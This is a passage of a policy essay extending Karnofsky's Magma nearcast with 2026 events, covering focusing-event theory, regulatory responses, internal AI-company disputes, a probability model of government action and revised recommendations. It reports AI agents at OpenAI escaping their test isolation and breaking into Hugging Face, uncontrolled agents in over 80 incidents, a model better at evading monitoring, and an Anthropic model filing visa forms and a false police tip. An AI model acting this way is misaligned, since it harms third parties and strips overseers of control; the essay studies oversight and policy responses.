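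Magma should decide which uses it will refuse before the Pentagon depends on its model, and should expect to lose more than the contract if it refuses. It would be safer with suppliers and customers who could keep dealing with it if it were blacklisted, though most large cloud companies do military work.

These points change Karnofsky's deployment advice but not his alignment advice. They also matter to the planner choosing between lab-internal work and government inspectors. In 2026 the government acted on a competitor's report, through the Treasury Secretary, with little sign that its own experts had first compared Fable with other models. Skilled inspectors would have been very useful that week. The Commerce Department already has a small body of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change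 and found them extremely strong.

It is the closest US equivalent to IAIA, and in Magma's case it would need to work as Toner suggests. An inspector who looks only at releases would not see a powerful system during the 6 to 24 months that Magma holds it back, and outside researchers could not look for its flaws.

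## What past accidents and recent AI incidents did to policy

Officials cut off Fable in June 2026 because it might have helped somebody carry out an attack. In July, AI agents at OpenAI carried out a real attack on another company without being told to. Soares and Barnett had disagreed about whether society would respond sensibly to such events. Research on earlier accidents suggests that the response depends heavily on which proposals are ready at the time, and what happened in the months after July mostly fits that.

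### Why some disasters change the law

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that three things shape what the US government acts on, and that they develop more or less separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political climate, which shifts with elections and the public mood. Specialists often work on proposals for years, and many proposals begin as answers to a different problem. A new law becomes likely when somebody brings all three together, and a disaster gives them a short time to do it. Few people can write a good bill in a few weeks, so anyone who already has one has a large advantage.

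Political scientists call such disasters *focusing events*. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined them as sudden and fairly rare events that cause harm, or suggest that worse harm is possible, in a particular place or community. Officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time. Birkland called an event that fits this description a *potential* focusing event, since people may do nothing about it. After earthquakes, well-organised engineers and seismologists argued for safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

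### Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Sandy Hook

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. The American regulator had never approved it, because the official reviewing the application, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working since 1959 on a bill mainly about drug prices, and it was in trouble when The Washington Post told Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the bill, without most of the parts about prices, on 10 October.

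The new law made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the existing rules had kept it off the American market. The effectiveness requirement passed largely because it was already in Kefauver's bill. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half in the 1960s, though economists dispute how much of that the law caused.

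In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident changed how the United States ran its nuclear plants. Within nine months the industry had set up its own body to inspect them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better emergency plans in August 1980, and it expanded its existing program of stationing inspectors permanently at plants. Orders for new reactors had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, so the accident can't have caused most of that collapse, although people often say it ended the construction of new reactors.

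The response to the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, which killed 20 children and six adults, was much weaker. A very popular proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers was ready, but it got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. States passed 109 gun laws in the following year, according to the New York Times, and about two-thirds of them loosened restrictions. A ready proposal can still fail if its opponents are better organised than its supporters, and one event can push different legislatures in opposite directions. As with background checks, most Americans want more AI regulation but few base their vote on it.

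### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The agents got around the controls isolating them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were mostly trying to pass the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state attorney general's claim that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

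Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. The harm was small but suggested a much larger one, as in Birkland's definition of a focusing event. One OpenAI team had noticed agents getting onto the internet in late May, well before the public knew, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such failures.

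In Karnofsky's nearcast, the AI company Magma collects evidence of danger and uses it to argue for caution. At OpenAI, the evidence existed for weeks without reaching anyone who understood it and could act on it. A nearcast that treats the company as a single decision-maker leaves out this possibility.

### What OpenAI and METR did

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August, and OpenAI said the work on safeguards had brought significant costs and delays. OpenAI attributed the stricter safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused because of Astra alone.

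Three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma, also investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Birkland defines events like this as fairly rare, so planners can't count on another.

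METR then called for routine independent investigations after serious misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running and whether the agents deceived anybody. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training and judge whether the company's fix would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests a quick first report. Accident investigators in other industries work in a similar way, and legislators could adopt the idea after the next incident with little redrafting.

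### Which responses the break-in caused

Some responses plainly followed from the break-in, while others had begun long before it.

| Response in 2026 | Date | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | 23 July | Direct, though the idea is older |
| House bill on security standards for AI agents | 3 September | Its sponsors presented it as a response |
| California's two laws on AI audits | 9 September | Weak, because legislators introduced both in 2025 |
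| Senate negotiations on a safety bill | September | Weak, because a researcher's resignation was the main motive |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Public on 30 September | Unclear, because it may have started earlier |
| White House order to report incidents | 9 October | Indirect, because Anthropic's incidents prompted it |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Direct |
| AI safety caucus in the House | 19 November | Its founders cited the break-in |

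The Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of a proposal that was ready. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. It would also give the head of the Department of Homeland Security the power to have a system switched off if it is thought able to cause "catastrophic harm" (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill containing it. Moran later became a co-chair of the new caucus, which has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Four months after the break-in, the caucus's members were still looking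 for policies that both parties could support.

Two new California laws, which Newsom signed while the break-in was in the news, came closer to repeating the thalidomide story. One sets up independent organisations to assess the risks of newly released models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, as LaCasse explains in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI supported both, and a software trade association opposed them, saying they add to a patchwork of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But a check on released models would probably have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, because it was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

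Some officials seem to have misunderstood this. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" the experimental model. The states had reacted quickly, telling OpenAI by early August to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), but a quick reaction doesn't help much if the resulting rule covers the wrong models.

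The incidents' effect on the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, is harder to determine. Its investigation had been going on for weeks and began before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that it began in the summer. The agency had also questioned seven companies in 2025 about chatbots used by children. The break-in probably didn't start the investigation, but the break-in and the other incidents seem to have shaped it. The demands that OpenAI and Anthropic received on 14 October were each more than 50 pages long and included questions about security incidents and safeguards, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

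California's lawsuit against OpenAI has the firmest link to the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating after the attack and calls it "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents and had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

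The fines are unlikely to worry OpenAI. They are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a judge counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, or about five minutes of the company's third-quarter revenue. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change the practices and give up the profits from them, which would matter far more. The suit relies on an existing general law against unfair competition.

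At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. Florida had sued before the break-in (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In September, it cited reports of AI security incidents when it asked a court for a temporary order against the company. An incident can give officials new arguments in a dispute that began over something else.

### A fast rule after a smaller incident

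The quickest binding response followed much less serious events. In early October Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, none of which officials had processed. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. On 9 October the White House's AI task force announced that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", whereas its earlier accord with the companies had been voluntary. But the announcement named no penalty, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

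The government may have moved faster here because it was one of the victims. One of Soares's readers suggested that reactions depend on whether a danger touches the people in charge. The order also came after a summer of incidents, so it may have been a response to all of them and not just to the visa forms. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Restricting AI, speeding it up or taking it over

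Most of the responses since July restrict AI companies or make them reveal more. The most severe proposal may be a ban on developing superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning in September. The Kill Switch Act would restrict companies and also give the state direct control over whether a model runs. The June directive had shown that officials can sometimes take such control without a new law.

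None of the responses tried to speed up AI for national security reasons, though an incident can also lead to that. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States sped up its own work. Within a year it had set up NASA and a military research agency, and was paying for far more science teaching. The Hugging Face break-in was different because the agents belonged to an American company. If Chinese AI agents had done the same, officials might well have told OpenAI to move faster. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game also responded according to whom they blamed.

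Officials can also be hostile to AI companies without wanting AI safety rules. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the companies were frightening Americans to win regulations that would keep out smaller competitors, while his agency was investigating them. An official who is angry with Magma's rival may therefore not support Magma's proposals.

### Putting incidents into a plan

Suppose serious AI incidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and each leads to binding government action with probability *q*, regardless of the others. The average number of actions in *T* years is then *rqT*, and the chance of none at all is exp(−*rqT*). So

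chance of at least one binding action = 1 − exp(−*rqT*)

With two serious incidents a year, *q* = 0.3 and a period of 1.5 years, *rqT* is 0.9 and the chance is about 59%. That period is about right for Magma if the company is a year from transformative AI and delays for six months, Karnofsky's minimum. Over three years the chance would be 83%. Assuming a frozen world amounts to setting *q* to zero, which makes the chance zero however many incidents there are.

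The 2026 record provides little evidence about *q*. Of the two sets of incidents that drew the most attention, one led to a federal rule within a day or two of the company's report to the government, and the other led to bills and a lawsuit. Whether *q* is nearer 0 or 0.5 depends partly on whether an order without penalties counts as binding.

The formula also leaves out the delay between an incident and the rule. If a rule takes *d* years to arrive, only incidents in the first *T* − *d* years count, and past delays have varied enormously:

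| Delay | Example | Chance of a rule within 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | The formula as it stands | 59% |
| 3 months | US drug law after the thalidomide story | 53% |
| 17 months | Emergency planning after Three Mile Island | 5% |
| Over 5 years | US order to stop funding dangerous pathogen research after COVID | 0% |

Having a proposal ready mostly shortens *d*, and the table suggests that this can matter more than anything else in the formula.

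The formula assumes that incidents don't influence one another, which is surely wrong. Each incident may make the next more alarming, or people may get used to them. Incidents can also cluster, because one company's disclosure can lead others to check their own records. Both *r* and *q* will change as models improve and elections replace officials, and *q* should be higher for an accident that kills people. Companies also influence *r*, since an incident that nobody reveals can't lead to a law. If the White House's reporting order works, *r* will rise even if accidents don't become more common. Governments also act on AI for other reasons, as they did over data centres, so the true chance of some action is higher than the formula implies.

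Most seriously, the formula leaves out what kind of action is taken. The hypothetical planner should prepare government inspectors if the chance of a frozen world is below 60%, and the formula puts that chance at 41%. But suppose only a third of binding actions gave inspectors anything to do, and the rest left the planner's payoffs unchanged. The chance of an action that helps would fall to 26%, and lab-internal work would be the better choice. A planner therefore needs to know what the ready proposals contain as well as how often accidents happen.

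### What Magma should have ready

Karnofsky wants people to prepare policies before they need them, and the 2026 record makes this much more urgent. Magma should finish a draft rule before it has any alarming evidence and give it to a few legislators from both parties. The draft should cover models that companies use only internally, because the July incident came from such a model and California's new assessments cover released models. It should also let outside investigators start work within days, and METR's proposal is the obvious starting point for that.

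Magma needs a plan for its own accidents too. OpenAI's largest training run was on hold for at least part of the summer, and nothing obliged its competitors to wait. A similar accident could use up months of the lead that Magma was saving for safety work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it wasn't monitoring those tests that way. Using the same safeguards for internal tests as for products would set Magma back much less than a pause. Magma should also publish its incidents before a government asks, because the difference between 80 and 27 is now part of a lawsuit.

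## Documented splits inside AI companies

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to a letter from House Democrats that cites The New York Times and is summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Karnofsky's nearcast leaves out such disputes because it treats Magma, its hypothetical AI company, as a single decision-maker.

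### One decision-maker or several

The political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three different ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971):

- **Rational actor.** A government has goals and picks the option that serves them best. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba because a blockade was firm but left the Soviet Union room to back down.
- **Organisational routine.** A government is a collection of organisations that mostly do what they have practised. Soviet troops built the missile sites in the same layout as at home and hardly hid them, so American analysts recognised them from the air.
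- **Bargaining.** People with different jobs and interests argue, and the decision is whatever comes out of the argument. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes and others a blockade, and the Air Force couldn't promise to destroy every missile.

Karnofsky's Magma is a rational actor. The bargaining model would instead divide it into groups, roughly like this:

| Group | What it tends to want | What it can do |
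|---|---|---|
| Executives | Growth, and control of the company | Set deadlines, allocate computing power, dismiss people |
| Board | Whatever the charter or the shareholders require | Replace the chief executive |
| Safety staff | Time for tests, and better monitoring | Object, resign, warn outsiders |
| Other researchers | Computing power, and valuable shares | Join a rival |
| Sales staff | New models to sell | Promise customers a date |
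| Investors | A return on their money | Withhold funding, sell, sue |
| Large partners | A steady supply of models | Withhold computing power, hire the staff |

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the bargaining model understates the responsibility of the person in charge, because a president chooses his advisers and can overrule them. The objection also applies to a chief executive who hires the safety team. But OpenAI's board crisis showed that a chief executive's power can depend on the other groups.

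### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for Altman's dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back by 22 November, after two interim chief executives, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer's role on the board, according to Silicon UK.

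The law firm that reviewed OpenAI's leadership crisis blamed a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Under either account, the directors had full legal power to change the leadership but couldn't make the change last a week.

### Departures of safety staff

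Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was working at OpenAI at the time and told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about its culture predated the crisis. He estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there had left by August 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

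Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, for allegedly leaking information. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's own account that he had sent the board a memo about weak security and got an official warning for it. Both accounts could be partly true.

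OpenAI has since disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the goal of making AGI benefit everybody, and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that strong research leaders in each area still reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Spreading safety staff among other teams may bring them closer to the products, but it also leaves nobody whose job is to argue for delay on behalf of a whole team.

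In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a letter warning that the world was in peril.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September had far more political effect. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and three senators who had disagreed about AI began working on the same bill. The New York City Council, which was considering AI bills, then invited him to a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City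 hearing* (2026).

Coxon's warning may have spread further than Sharma's because the Hugging Face break-in came between them. Kingdon's theory would predict this effect, since officials were already paying attention to the problem. In the same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). So the company's chief executive and a researcher who had just quit were both warning about the pace of AI.

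### Protests over military work

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

Staff had less success in 2026. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic. After criticism from staff and customers, the company added wording against surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google agreed to do it anyway.

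One likely reason for the difference is that executives had just seen from Anthropic's case what a company could lose by refusing the Pentagon, whereas Google risked one fairly small contract in 2018. Staff protests can still change the wording of an agreement, but Magma shouldn't expect them to stop its leaders from signing one.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. A week later, the three published a four-page letter disputing the company's account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest description.

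| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Their account of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally |
| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI monitorable | He had put safety above the company's near-term interests |
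| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI said she had opened an executive's email, but it had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it |

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

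According to the House Democrats, OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the employees of leaking model designs. It had reason to worry about leaks, because police had shortly before arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

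Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Using self-deleting messages doesn't prove a leak, but it also removes evidence that could clear someone. Korbak's obvious defence was that talking to METR was his job, but that doesn't cover every possible conversation with Greenblatt. OpenAI could have made its case much stronger by naming the rule each person broke.

The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right than on the timing. Colleagues will have noticed that the person who dealt with METR lost his job about a month after METR published its findings. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow METR's work. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

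### Two messages from Google DeepMind

A company can also give contradictory accounts without any open dispute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind said AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab credited a better-than-expected model to more computing power and investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

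AI may have become much more useful within weeks, or the two statements may have used different definitions. They also had different purposes, since a technical report measures progress against a trend and an executive in an interview is explaining success. Under the rational-actor model, one statement must be wrong or out of date, while under the bargaining model they are answers from people with different jobs, and neither is quite the company's view.

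This makes it harder for Magma to estimate its lead. If AI is speeding up Google's research, a rival that looks six months behind may be three months behind. IAIA shouldn't rely on a public statement about this. It would need the measurements themselves and a chance to question the people who made them.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Thirteen current and former employees signed a letter in June 2024 asking AI companies for "a right to warn." Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they called for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while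 many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

California has since closed part of the gap. Its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't list outside researchers among those to whom employees can safely report, so it might not help someone fired for talking to one.

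The evidence that internal reporting works is poor. Two employees warned OpenAI's executives before the break-in, but the tests went ahead. Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the incident on 10 August, and in September Representative Greg Casar called its response insufficient (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). The response didn't mention the employees' warnings, which lawmakers learned about from a newspaper. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to keep the company's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

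### Evaluators inside the building

Outside evaluators can look for problems without an employee having to risk their job. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

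These agreements are too new to judge. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report and its investigation of the July break-in are encouraging precedents. But examiners were already working inside the largest American banks before the financial crisis of 2008, with legal powers that METR lacks, and they did not prevent it. A company that invited evaluators in can probably ask them to leave. Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees may now be more careful.

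### What boards can do

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with the power to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. Magma would want somebody to have a power close to this, but there is little public sign that the committee has used it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking about the committee and why OpenAI had deployed its Astra model knowing that it was better at evading monitoring. The three dismissed employees addressed their own letter to the committee and two other advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The public answer came from the company a day later.

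Investors can also limit a board. In 2025 OpenAI stood to lose part of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of the year, while former employees, including Steven Adler, campaigned against the plan, according to Fortune. OpenAI's 2023 directors might have lasted longer with a replacement chief executive whom the staff trusted, a public explanation, and a partner willing to keep supplying computing power.

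### Disputes that nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because somebody leaked, resigned, protested or lost a job. Staff who persuade their managers to postpone a release have no reason to post about it. Suppose a company has 20 serious disputes over safety, and the safety staff win 15. If one of those wins becomes public, along with four of the five losses, outsiders see five cases and conclude that safety staff lose 80% of the time, when they actually lose 25% of the time.

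The record is also mostly about OpenAI, which may have more disputes or employees who are more willing to talk. Almost nothing is public about disputes inside Chinese developers, and a company with no known disputes may have kept them private. So the cases can show that a certain kind of split happens and how it can end, but not how often it happens.

### Making a delay last

Some researchers may leave Magma if it delays, because they want to ship, and some safety staff may leave if it doesn't. Both groups would take knowledge to rivals, and the researchers may persuade investors that the delay is a mistake.

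If there is a 3% chance each month that somebody overturns the delay, for example after a change of leadership, the delay has an 83% chance (0.97⁶) of lasting six months and a 48% chance of lasting 24 months. A rival that has promised to wait may also change course. In the earlier example, Magma should wait six months only if the chance that the follower holds back is above about 64%. A follower that sincerely promises to wait but has an 8% chance each month of changing its mind has only a 61% chance of keeping its promise for six months.

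Splits also weaken the case for lab-internal work in the planner's table. If there is a 30% chance that the company breaks up the team and wastes the work, the work's expected value falls from 3 to 2.1 in the frozen world and from 1 to 0.7 in the reacting world. The planner should then prepare government inspectors whenever the chance of a frozen world is below 75%, rather than below 60%. The 30% is invented, but leaving out internal politics amounts to assuming that the chance of a breakup is zero.

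Karnofsky's advice on alignment still holds, though somebody has to protect the people doing the work. His advice on delay needs more changes. Before the delay begins, Magma should write down who can end it and on what evidence, and require approval from both the board and a safety committee that the chief executive can't dismiss. It should explain the plan to staff and large partners, whose support the OpenAI board lacked in 2023. It could also postpone employee share sales until the safety work is finished, so that employees don't lose money by waiting. IAIA should give employees a direct and legally protected way to report to it, and ask a sample of them in private whether the company's account is true.

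## How recommendations change when politics is allowed to vary

Nearly every force so far has changed the advice to Magma on waiting, but hardly any has changed the advice on alignment. A sceptic could say this was inevitable, because holding governments and rivals fixed steers planners towards work inside the company, the only thing left to improve. Karnofsky's own recommendations are a good test of this objection.

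### Seven recommendations under pressure

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the deployment problem gives Magma and IAIA roughly seven jobs. The table shows how the case for each job changes when a force he held fixed is allowed to vary. "Weaker" means that the job would do less good or that Magma would find it harder to finish. Readers could reasonably disagree with a few of these judgements.

| Recommendation | Government control | Public backlash | Close rivals | Divided company | Supply shock |
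|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Weaker | Same | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Security | Stronger | Same | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Deals between companies | Mixed | Same | Stronger, except mergers | Weaker | Weaker |
| Monitoring | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Same |
| Selective information sharing | Possibly reversed | Same | Stronger | Weaker | Same |
| Policy groundwork | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
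| Suppression as a last resort | Mixed | Same | Weaker | Same | Weaker |

Alignment research becomes a weaker recommendation in four columns because Magma may be unable to finish it. Officials may lock out foreign researchers, executives may break up the team, or a slump may take away its chips. The research is still recommended because anyone who builds the system needs it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of advice by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, points out that competitors will adopt an alignment method if it takes few enough resources, while those racing hard will refuse one that takes many. So Magma should value methods that take few resources more if it has close rivals than if it has two years to spare.

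The security recommendation gets stronger in every column except backlash, but Magma can no longer do the hardest part alone. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that stopping the best state hackers from stealing a model would take measures too extreme for a company that wants to move fast. He cites RAND's view that the highest level of protection isn't currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. He also regrets emphasising theft of model weights so much, since this may have drawn effort away from many duller protections.

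When rivals are close, Magma needs deals more but will find them harder to get. In 2022 Karnofsky listed deals among Magma's main tools. In 2026 he wrote that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, voluntary deals will bring in only the companies that were already willing to wait, and Magma will need a government for the rest. Mergers are the exception, because they remove a possible check on Magma's AI.

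Monitoring might be cheaper than Karnofsky could have known. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. Devices to check how these centres are used would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new centre. These figures come from people who want such a scheme, so the cost estimate may be low, but even several times that cost would be small next to the cost of the chips. The entry for government control is mixed because officials can make companies accept inspectors, while IAIA would struggle to inspect a project that a government runs itself.

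The recommendation on information sharing depends most on politics. Karnofsky wants Magma to tell cautious companies things that it keeps from reckless ones, and fast followers are a reason to be even more selective. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States and China to agree to slow down, and under that agreement companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models. Secrecy would then make cheating easier and leave outsiders unable to judge what is safe. One reader of their plan instead wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading new algorithms. Lukas Finnveden replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Karnofsky's advice to share selectively could therefore be too open or too closed, depending on what the two governments agree.

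Policy groundwork is the only recommendation that gets stronger in every column. In Karnofsky's experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, so a law is much easier to pass if developers already do what it requires. Some work inside labs therefore also lays policy groundwork, so a planner doesn't always have to choose between the two.

Suppression looks worse when followers publish their weights, because a threat cannot undo publication. A government that controls its own AI project may also use the threat for advantage. The AI Futures Project would have countries agree to this measure at the outset rather than leave it until the end. If the agreement collapsed, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. A threat that both sides have accepted in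 advance is probably less dangerous than one that IAIA improvises in an emergency.

### Who has to act

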